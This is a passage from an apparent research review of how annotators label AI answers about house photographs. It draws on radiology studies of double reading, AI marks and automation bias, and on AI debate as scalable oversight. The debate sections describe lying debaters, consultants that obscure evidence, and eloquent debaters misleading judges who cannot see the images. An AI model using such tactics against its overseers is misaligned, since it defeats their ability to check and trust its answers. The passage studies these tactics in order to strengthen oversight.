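Radiologists' misses seem to overlap less. In a Norwegian trial described in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, two readers independently examined image stacks from 24,301 women and two others examined ordinary mammograms. The stack readers found 194 and 189 cancers, and 227 between them. The mammogram readers found 146 and 152, and 175 between them. Adding the second reader increased detection by 17 to 20 per cent for stacks and 15 to 20 per cent for ordinary mammograms,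 so a second reader did not clearly help more when there were more images. These counts leave out any cancers that both readers missed or that the group dismissed when it reviewed the positive scores.

The benefit also depends on whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second also recalled her 74.7 per cent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 per cent if it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the decision made almost no difference. If the second reader copies a recall, the case skips arbitration because the two readers agree.

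Among women recalled under the hidden system, 22.1 per cent had cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent under the other system, but cancer detection did not differ clearly. Most centres used only one of the two systems, so other differences between centres could explain part of the difference. Only one of the five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* hid decisions.

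For house summaries, this evidence favours hiding the first annotator's label from the second and sending disagreements to a third. If annotators have to mark the photograph behind their choice, the third can go straight to photo 31, whereas a majority vote does not require anyone to look at it again. The third annotator's workload depends on which cases need arbitration. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the centre that arbitrated only disagreements sent 3.9 per cent of cases to arbitration, and the one that arbitrated every recall sent 11.3 per cent.

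### Feedback on parts of an answer

Annotators can judge an answer piece by piece, whereas two readers of a mammogram each give a verdict on the whole case. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is an early example for images. It argued that whole-answer rankings are ambiguous when each answer has its own strengths and mistakes. Its annotators rewrote the parts of an answer that contradicted the image. They corrected about 1,400 answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each.

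The original and the corrected answer form a preference pair that differs only where the annotator changed something, much like the pairs of captions with one altered fact. Training used DPO with extra weight on the corrected words. In place of the usual log-probability of an answer, it used

log π(y | x) = (1/N) [Σ_unchanged log p + γ Σ_corrected log p]

where p is the probability of each token (a word or part of one) and γ is 5. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which stops longer answers from scoring higher.

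On a test of 146 questions, the share of answers that got an object wrong fell from 33.6 to 21.9 per cent, and the share with any error fell from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent. The corrections account for only about half of the second improvement. Training on an existing set of questions and answers about images, without any corrections, lowered the share with any error to 65.1 per cent. Adding the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered it to 57.5 per cent, and giving corrected words extra weight lowered it to 55.5 per cent. Training on 200 corrections lowered the error rate about as much as training on 2,200 ranking labels from another dataset, but those labels also concerned different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form of feedback. The results are also only indirect evidence that annotators judge parts more accurately than wholes, because they measure the trained model's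 performance.

In M-HalDetect, another dataset from that period, people marked segments as accurate, inaccurate or analytical, according to the survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024). Yu and colleagues object that marking an error does not give the model the correct statement.

Later systems mostly replaced the annotators with AI models. *RLAIF-V* (2024) splits answers into claims, which are easier to judge than whole answers, so a less capable model can judge them. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a model lists the points on which two descriptions differ, then checks each point against the image. The result may favour either description, both or neither. Three experts reviewed about 300 of the model's judgements and found 87 per cent correct.

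*ClaimDiff-RL* also has a rule for combining the points into one score. For description A compared with B, it is

R = ½ − ½ × (E_A − E_B) / (W × D)

where E_A and E_B are the weighted numbers of errors, D is the number of differences and W is the largest weight. (The rule also limits the fraction to between −1 and 1.) Suppose that answer A gets the colour of the front door wrong, a minor error with weight 1, and answer B denies the stain, a serious one with weight 1.6. A's score is ½ − ½ × (1 − 1.6) / (1.6 × 2) = 0.59, so A is better. If all errors counted equally, the score would be 0.5 and the answers would tie.

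In these experiments, models trained on whole-answer scores made fewer false claims but also left out more facts and wrote shorter descriptions. *BalCapRL* (2026) addresses the same problem by scoring both the share of claims that are true and the share of important facts that the description includes.

### Twelve claims and 40 photographs

The same approach could work for people judging the house summaries, though no published experiment appears to have tested it on preference labels. Suppose a summary contains 12 claims, such as "the kitchen window is cracked". Software selects the three most relevant photographs for each claim, much as the Universal Verifier selects screenshots for each criterion. The annotator then has 12 × 3 = 36 views to make, which take 216 seconds at the earlier model's six seconds per view.

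Opening all 40 photographs once would take 240 seconds, so checking the claims saves little time. The main advantage is that the annotator knows what to look for in each photograph. With 120 photographs, checking the claims would still take 216 seconds, while opening every photograph would take 720.

The annotator needs a way to mark claims that the photographs do not settle. In *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), models check statements by judging whether an image supports each claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper's rule rejects the whole statement if the image contradicts even one important claim. That rule would often reject both house summaries, so a preference label needs something closer to the weighted count above.

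The software may also choose the wrong photographs. If the three include the decisive one for 90 per cent of claims, the annotator will check about one of the summary's 12 claims without seeing it. If the mistakes are independent, only 28 per cent of summaries would have the right photographs for all 12.

To confirm "There is no water damage", the annotator must check all 40 photographs, which takes 240 seconds. Checking only three would leave 37 that could show damage, and a single photograph showing it would disprove the claim. *BalCapRL* accepts a claim only if a person could point to the thing in the image, which is impossible for an absence. Checking three photographs for each of the other 11 claims brings the total to 73 looks and 438 seconds.

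Four reviewers could split the 40 photographs, ten each, and finish in 60 seconds. Photo 31 would go to the fourth reviewer. If that reviewer recognises the stain 80 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier, the group finds it equally often. If each reviewer instead opened ten photographs at random, each would have a 20 per cent chance of finding the stain, and the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, for the same amount of work. Dividing the photographs avoids duplicate looks, but if the fourth reviewer overlooks the stain, nobody else will catch it.

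Dividing the photographs among reviewers does not remove the problem of false alarms. With a d′ of 3 for each photograph, a reviewer who allows 5 per cent false alarms over ten photographs detects the stain 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for one person who applies the same limit to all 40. But four such reviewers together would raise a false alarm for 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 per cent, of undamaged houses. If they became strict enough to reduce this to 5 per cent, their combined detection rate would fall to 49 per cent.

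An arbiter could resolve this by examining only the photographs that reviewers flag. If the arbiter has the same d′ and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per photograph, they would confirm 91 per cent of the real stains flagged. The system would then catch 61 per cent of stains (0.67 × 0.91) and raise false alarms for about 1 per cent of undamaged houses. This assumes that the arbiter's errors are independent of the reviewers'. Both may well mistake the same shadow for a stain, so the real benefit would be smaller.

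### What gets lost between the parts

Some claims concern several photographs together. If a summary lists three bedrooms in a house, four reviewers might report one, one, two and one. The total is five, but two reviewers may have seen the same bedroom from opposite corners. To count correctly, someone has to decide which photographs show the same room. Checking a claim that a crack has widened requires photographs from two dates, which may have gone to different people.

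Breaking up sentences causes related problems. "The bedroom with the new window has a stained ceiling" could become "a bedroom has a new window" and "a bedroom has a stained ceiling". Both could be true even if these are different bedrooms. In *VisExMEM* (2026), models link each claim to the parts of an image needed to check it, and their instructions include specific warnings about counts, negation, spatial order and the identity of similar objects. In a set of 40 photographs, the similar objects may appear in different images.

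Developers could avoid some of these errors by grouping photographs by room before dividing them, and by having one person who can see the full set check claims about the whole house. That person would still have to search many photographs, but to answer a narrower question.

Omissions are harder to handle, because if both summaries leave out the stain, checking their claims will not reveal it. A separate description of the image helps. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the model found an average of 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human-written description to compare against, but only 0.44 without one.

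The four reviewers could provide such a description by each listing the defects in their own ten photographs before anyone reads the summaries. They would be looking for any kind of defect, and people did worst at this sort of broad search in the laboratory, but each reviewer would have only ten photographs to search.

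## AI assistance for the reviewer: evidence from mammography and CT

Software could point the four reviewers to suspicious patches in their photographs, so that they would not have to search each one unaided. Radiologists already use several kinds of assistance:

- Marking: software highlights suspicious places on the images.
- Triage: software scores each case, and the score determines how soon radiologists read it or how many of them do.
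- Independent reading: software gives its own verdict, either in place of one radiologist or in addition to the usual ones.
- Drafting: software writes a report for a radiologist to correct.

In four stroke centres, software checked CT scans for blocked brain arteries and alerted the treatment team. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner among 243 treated patients. This result measures speed and does not show whether radiologists missed less.

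### Marks on stacks and on single slices

In *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) tested whether marks help more when there are more images. Sixteen students without medical training searched simulated breasts for either a speck 0.3 millimetres across or a mass of about 7 millimetres. They saw either a stack of 64 slices or a single slice, which went through the middle of the target if there was one. Half the cases contained a target, and the students knew which kind to look for. They searched every case with and without marks, at least two weeks apart, and had no time limit.

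An image-recognition model placed the marks, which were square boxes. The stacks that students searched for the speck contained an average of four or five boxes each. At least one box covered the target in 31 of the 40 cases that had a target.

| Target and display | Hits, without → with marks | Missed without looking at it | Missed after looking at it | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck, stack | 71.4 → 89.2% | 19.7 → 7.0% | 8.9 → 3.8% | 43 → 28 s |
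| Speck, single slice | 79.7 → 84.0% | 5.6 → 1.7% | 14.7 → 14.2% | 14 → 11 s |
| Mass, stack | 74.5 → 79.4% | 7.1 → 3.6% | 18.5 → 17.0% | 32 → 29 s |
| Mass, single slice | 77.8 → 83.1% | 2.8 → 0.9% | 19.4 → 16.0% | 11 → 11 s |

Marks raised the hit rate most for specks in stacks, and false alarms did not increase (14.6 per cent without marks, 12.7 per cent with them). The average hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of 1.6 without marks and 2.4 with them, so the students became better at telling stacks with a speck from stacks without one, and not just more willing to report a speck.

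Most of the improvement came from specks that students would never have looked at without the marks. Their unaided gaze covered 14 per cent of a stack but 58 per cent of a single slice, which left few unexamined specks in the slice for the marks to reveal. Students who covered the least of the stacks tended to benefit the most. Marks, like extra viewing time, helped much less with targets that people had looked at but not recognised.

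The marks also made people search less. Students covered only 9 per cent of each stack when they had boxes to check, which might have made them miss more of the specks without a box. We can't tell from the averages whether it did. If students reported every marked speck, they reported about 52 per cent of the unmarked ones, well below the 71 per cent they found unaided, but if they reported 95 per cent of the marked specks, they reported 69 per cent of the unmarked ones, close to the unaided rate.

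### Computer-aided detection in practice

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, software that marks mammograms. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. These figures come from Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

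In an early experiment, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening. With the software's marks, the radiologists identified 42.1 per cent of the cancers, compared with 32.2 per cent without them, but they also recalled 23.9 per cent of the women without cancer, compared with 16.9 per cent. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 0.5, so the marks may only have made the radiologists more willing to report something.

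A randomised trial of 31,057 women in England, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using the software with two readers working without it. Most of the women's mammograms were read both ways. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers found 199. The recall rate was slightly higher with the software, at 3.9 per cent against 3.4 per cent. The trial did not compare a single reader with and without the software, which is the comparison that matters to a clinic with one reader per mammogram.

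Joshua Fenton and colleagues made that comparison in ordinary American practice, using 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with the software, recalls rose by 32 per cent and biopsies by 20 per cent, but cancer detection did not clearly improve. The share of healthy women cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, according to NEJM Clinician.

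Lehman and colleagues later examined 625,625 digital mammograms to see whether newer images and more practice with the software had changed the result. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women whether or not they used the software. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it found 83.3 per cent of cancers with it and 89.6 per cent without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this difference because it comes from a subgroup and the software was not assigned at random. They also cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report some visible abnormalities when the software had not marked them.

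The rarity of cancer explains much of the contrast with the experiment on stacks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, at best, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. This is two to four false marks per woman, no more than the students saw in each stack. But half of the students' stacks contained a target, so roughly one box in eleven was right. A radiologist who has dismissed a thousand false marks has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may dismiss the one that shows a cancer.

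The same could happen to annotators if stains were rare and software marked three patches in every set of photographs. Good results on test sets full of stains would not show how annotators treat the software's marks in ordinary work.

### Scores that decide how many people read a mammogram

Newer systems learn from large collections of mammograms and make fewer mistakes. The Swedish MASAI trial used one of them mainly to allocate work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious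 findings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final result. The table combines it with earlier results that Sánchez summarises. Interval cancers are those that screening fails to detect and doctors then diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

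| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled, first 80,033 participants | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The rise in detection is statistically clear. For interval cancers, the researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.18), which rules out such an increase but does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

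AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. If every examination in the other group had two readings, about one in nine in the AI group had a second reader. The reduction therefore came from leaving out second readings, which a developer who uses one annotator per pair cannot do. Each reading may have taken as long as before. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. Two thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but pooling the comparable ones showed no overall reduction. More than half of the 48 had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

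MASAI can't show whether the extra cancers were detected because of the marks or the scores. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that scores could change how people read, because cancer is much more common among high-scoring examinations. In laboratory experiments, people need less evidence to report a target when targets are common, so radiologists may be more willing to report a cancer in a case with a score of 10. They might also become less alert when reading low-scoring cases.

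*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, compares three ways of using AI. In its results, a ratio above 1 means that more cancers were detected, or more women were recalled, than with standard reading.

| Use of AI | Cancers detected (95% interval) | Women recalled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Replacing one human reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
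| Marks shown during a single reading | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

The triage studies set their thresholds to preserve each programme's usual detection rate, so a ratio close to 1 is unsurprising. The large ratio for marks comes from only two studies, both American and both of tomosynthesis. It fits the finding that marks help most in image stacks, but the interval is too wide to confirm that finding.

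AI's effect on recalls for further tests depends on how clinics set up the system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recalls fell by about 20 per cent in a Danish programme, rose by 13 per cent in a Spanish one and hardly changed in PRAIM, a nationwide German study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which an extra reading by AI detected more cancers but increased recalls by 11.3 per cent and workload by 6 per cent. Simulated AI triage in the same programme reduced workload by 44 per cent but missed one cancer that double reading had found.

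These settings may not transfer between sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with Google's system increased detection by 17.7 per cent and cut reading time by 32 per cent. When the researchers ran the system live at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because the incoming images differed too much from the earlier ones.

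A larger trial, called EDITH, has started recruiting in England (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Wrong marks and missing marks

A trial like MASAI measures the average effect of AI across cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong. Experiments that include deliberate errors can measure the effect in each group separately. They test for automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it.

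In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI marks on brain scans affect readers. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

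| Reader's experience | Mammograms in the right category: correct advice → wrong advice | Brain scans with a false mark that readers rated unremarkable: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7 → 19.8% | 63.3 → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3 → 24.8% | 60.0 → 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3 → 45.5% | 63.3 → 63.3% |

Experience reduced the effect in both experiments, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the right category for fewer than half of the mammograms when the advice was wrong. The brain-scan percentages come from only 30 readings per group, which is too few to show that false marks do not affect experts.

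The experiment with mammograms exaggerates how much wrong advice would harm radiologists' readings in practice. It compares wrong advice with correct advice, so part of each drop comes from losing the help of correct advice. The advice was also wrong far more often than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. But annotators of house photographs are unlikely to be building inspectors, so the least experienced radiologists may be the best guide to how they behave.

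Warnings and training may not solve the problem. Sánchez's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. It also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

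AI can also reduce readers' accuracy when it fails to mark an abnormality. In a study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers interpreted 60 mammography examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result agrees with the finding about unmarked abnormalities that Lehman and colleagues cite.

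Whether this loss outweighs the benefit depends on how often the software misses a stain. Suppose it leaves 10 per cent of stains unmarked and annotators find 32 percentage points fewer of those. This lowers the overall hit rate by 3.2 points, so the marks only have to raise the hit rate for the other stains by 3.6 points to compensate. If the software leaves 40 per cent unmarked, the overall loss is 12.8 points and the marks have to raise the hit rate for the other stains by 21 points.

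### Drafts that need checking

Checking a drafted report, like checking claims one by one, does not prompt the reviewer to look for omissions. Tanno and colleagues counted corrections, which reveals only the errors that radiologists noticed. Planting known errors in drafts would also show how many they overlook.

A similar trial used written advice about patients instead of reports on images. Sánchez reports that 44 physicians worked through six cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the model's advice contained serious errors in three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the course did not fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

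Even a highly accurate model may not help people much if they cannot tell when to believe it. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, an older language model. Their median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. The trial did not test that explanation, but if it is correct, it is another reason to have drafts cite a photograph for each defect.

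### Judging before seeing the marks

None of these experiments measured preference labels, so applying their results to annotators requires inference. Annotators could search and judge first, then see the software's marks and decide whether to change their label. Lehman and colleagues mention several clinical studies in which radiologists worked in this order. Keeping the readers separate from the software has also worked. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send the case to a group discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than ordinary double reading.

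The earlier model can show what the order might change. In that model, an annotator has 40 photographs, six seconds for each and an 80 per cent chance of recognising the stain. Here, an assistant also marks five of the photographs. A good assistant marks the one with the stain 77.5 per cent of the time, the same rate as the boxes in the experiment by Klein and colleagues, and a poor assistant marks it 30 per cent of the time.

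| What the annotator does | Time | Finds the stain, good assistant | Finds the stain, poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 20 photographs at random, no marks | 120 s | 40% | 40% |
| Opens only the five marked photographs | 30 s | 62% | 24% |
| Opens the five marked, then 15 others | 120 s | 70% | 48% |
| Opens 20 at random, then the marked ones | up to 150 s | 71% | 52% |

The order itself matters little. Opening 15 photographs at random and then the five marked ones would take 120 seconds and find the stain 69 or 45 per cent of the time, slightly less than starting with the marks. The annotator does badly only when relying entirely on a poor assistant. Judging first is useful mainly if it keeps people searching, which is an untested assumption of the model.

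It also records what the annotator thought before seeing the marks. Annotators can still defer, as those who changed their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons may have done. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists judged mammograms before seeing an AI system's output. Some then changed the BI-RADS category, sometimes because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Asking annotators to identify the patch that changed their mind would help to distinguish corrections from deference.

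### Showing evidence and testing the unmarked images

An assistant can show annotators a suspicious patch in a photo or tell them that answer A is better. The radiology results favour showing the patch, since marks helped people find specks, while wrong categories from the assistant misled them badly. However, these results come from separate experiments with different tasks, so they don't directly compare showing evidence with giving a verdict. False marks on brain scans also misled inexperienced readers, even though they could inspect the marked place.

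Developers can measure the harm from missing marks more directly, as in the eye-tracking study. They could use pairs with known stains, leave the stained photograph unmarked in some of them, and compare how often annotators find the stain with and without an assistant. A test that includes only correctly marked photographs would make the assistant look better than it is.

These tests may need repeating as annotators get used to the assistant. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search live video of the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. In the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent for examinations they did without AI. Relying on the software may have made doctors worse at searching without it, but the patients or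 the season could also explain the difference, since nobody assigned the examinations at random.

### An assistant with different blind spots

Software is most useful when it detects what people miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either AI or human readers had missed, but not both. The median size was 9 millimetres for cancers that AI missed and 21 millimetres for those that human readers missed, so the two had partly different weaknesses.

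AI and human readers also miss some of the same cancers. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so not all of this gap reflects shared misses.

Annotators face an additional problem if the assistant resembles the model whose answers they are judging. Suppose the model overlooks a stain in photo 31 and therefore writes in answer B that there is no water damage. An assistant built on the same model may overlook the stain too and leave the photo unmarked. If annotators then search unmarked photos less carefully, they become more likely to choose B when it is wrong.

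Using a different model as the assistant should reduce this risk, but the radiology studies do not test whether it does, because their software was not judging its own output. Two models from different developers may also overlook the same faint stain. A developer could compare candidate assistants by collecting photographs with defects that the answering model did not mention and counting how many of those defects each assistant marks. An assistant that marks 90 per cent of all stains but only 20 per cent of the ones the answering model did not mention would be a poor choice, because annotators most need help with the defects the answers omit.

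## Debate between models about images the judge has not fully seen

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, or has seen less, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a method of scalable oversight, meaning a way for people to supervise AI work they could not reliably check unaided. If an assistant overlooks a stain in photo 31, the annotator has no reason to look for it based on the assistant's output. A second model might point out the stain if its training rewards it for proving the first one wrong.

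Both models see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say experiments will have to test this in each setting. When there is too much material for the judge to review, debaters can reveal small parts of it, but these must be genuine. In the house example, the software would have to display photo 31 itself rather than a debater's description of it.

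### Why one photograph is cheap to check

A single photograph can prove that there is a stain, so if a debater cites photo 31 of 40, the judge does not need to open the other 39. The judge also does not need to hear every possible argument, because a debater with a better objection would have raised it.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only logarithmically with input size. In their proof, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. Pointing to one of 40 photographs takes six bits, since 2⁶ is 64, and pointing to one of 120 takes seven. The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never misreads the evidence,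 but in practice a debater can miss a stain in a photograph or the judge can mistake a shadow for one.

### Recognising digits from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tried debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six bright pixels chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake a pixel.

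| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column gives the experiment's main result, but the judge there only had to choose between two digits. The other columns, where it chose among all ten, are a fairer comparison and show gains of 11.5 and 15 percentage points. The two-digit score was still not easy to achieve, because the honest debater had to defeat all nine possible lies about an image.

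Commitment also made the order of play less important. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5 per cent of the time when it moved second and 67.4 per cent when it moved first. With commitment, the figures were 90.4 and 87.4 per cent. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest treating a large difference between the two orders as a warning sign that the debate probably does not favour the truth. Preference labels have commitment built in, because both summaries exist before the debate starts.

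Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels and so could not show a gap where an 8 would have ink. Answer B's claim that there is no water damage has a similar problem, because no single photograph can show that damage is absent.

In these experiments, the debaters searched for the best pixels by testing moves on the judge itself, which was a neural network rather than a person. Irving and colleagues also had people debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult, but they played only informally and left a proper experiment to others.

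### Debates about pictures

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, May 2025) tested debate on questions about images, using four models with about 7 billion parameters each. When two models disagreed, each defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge, a text-only model, never saw the image. It read each debater's description of the image, rated the arguments for qualities such as relevance, and checked whether each debater's arguments matched that debater's description.

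They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer and the judge questions that model. The table shows accuracy on the questions where the models disagreed.

| Who answers | Molmo-O | Molmo-D | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 30.7% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 55.0% |
| Judge after consultancy | 46.5% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 59.9% |
| Judge after debate | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

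Debate did best for all four models, though its lead over consultancy was only 0.6 points for the strongest model. In consultancy, most models convinced the judge far more often than they were right. People can be misled in the same way. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many human errors in an earlier experiment happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

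The judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained in step-by-step reasoning, so part of the gain may have come from its own ability. It was still wrong about 40 per cent of the time, on hard questions that at least one model had failed. Fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision on the judge's explanations raised its average score on three benchmarks from 63.2 to 67.5 per cent. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent debater can mislead a blind judge by describing things that are not in the image. They leave to future work the study of judges who, like annotators, have partial access to the images.

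In *Debate with Images*, Fang, Hou and colleagues had debaters zoom in on or mark parts of an image to show the judge their evidence. The judge, a model that also had the whole image, decided whether an AI answer misrepresented what the answering model had seen. Across four models, showing evidence raised agreement with human verdicts by 2.3 to 5.5 percentage points over debates in words alone, and zooming in helped most. On a set of safety preferences where the images mattered less, showing evidence helped two of the models and slightly hurt the other two. The cases testing for deception had about one image each, so the results concern finding a detail within an image, not finding the right image among 40.

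### Experiments with text and code

No debate experiment appears to have measured how well people judge answers about large sets of images. The closest comparison to a hurried annotator comes from reading tests. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in which debate did not make judges more accurate when they had only a short time with a story. Debate did help in a later experiment where judges could not read the story, the debates were longer and judges could ask questions. Debate may therefore help less when annotators can look at some of the images, though the length of the debates could also explain the difference.

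*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate as a source of reward labels. One model wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, the judge, labelled it correct or incorrect. The tasks were programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, not photographs, and the judge could see everything. The measure was macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five combinations of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two.

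Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In one combination that did not benefit, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. This resembles automation bias in radiologists. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, so a single objection that cites a photograph might be enough for a preference label.

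The main evidence about people is also non-visual and comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy was almost unchanged (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

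The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 15 more answering correctly after the debate than before. If so, the 95 per cent interval around 57.6 is about 47 to 68, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants began below 50 per cent partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these people, but it is less clear that it made them reliable judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

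Most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (not a statistically significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. These models started well above the human participants, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. Still, a developer who uses a small model as the judge to save money cannot assume that it will benefit from debate as people did.

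### A debate about photo 31

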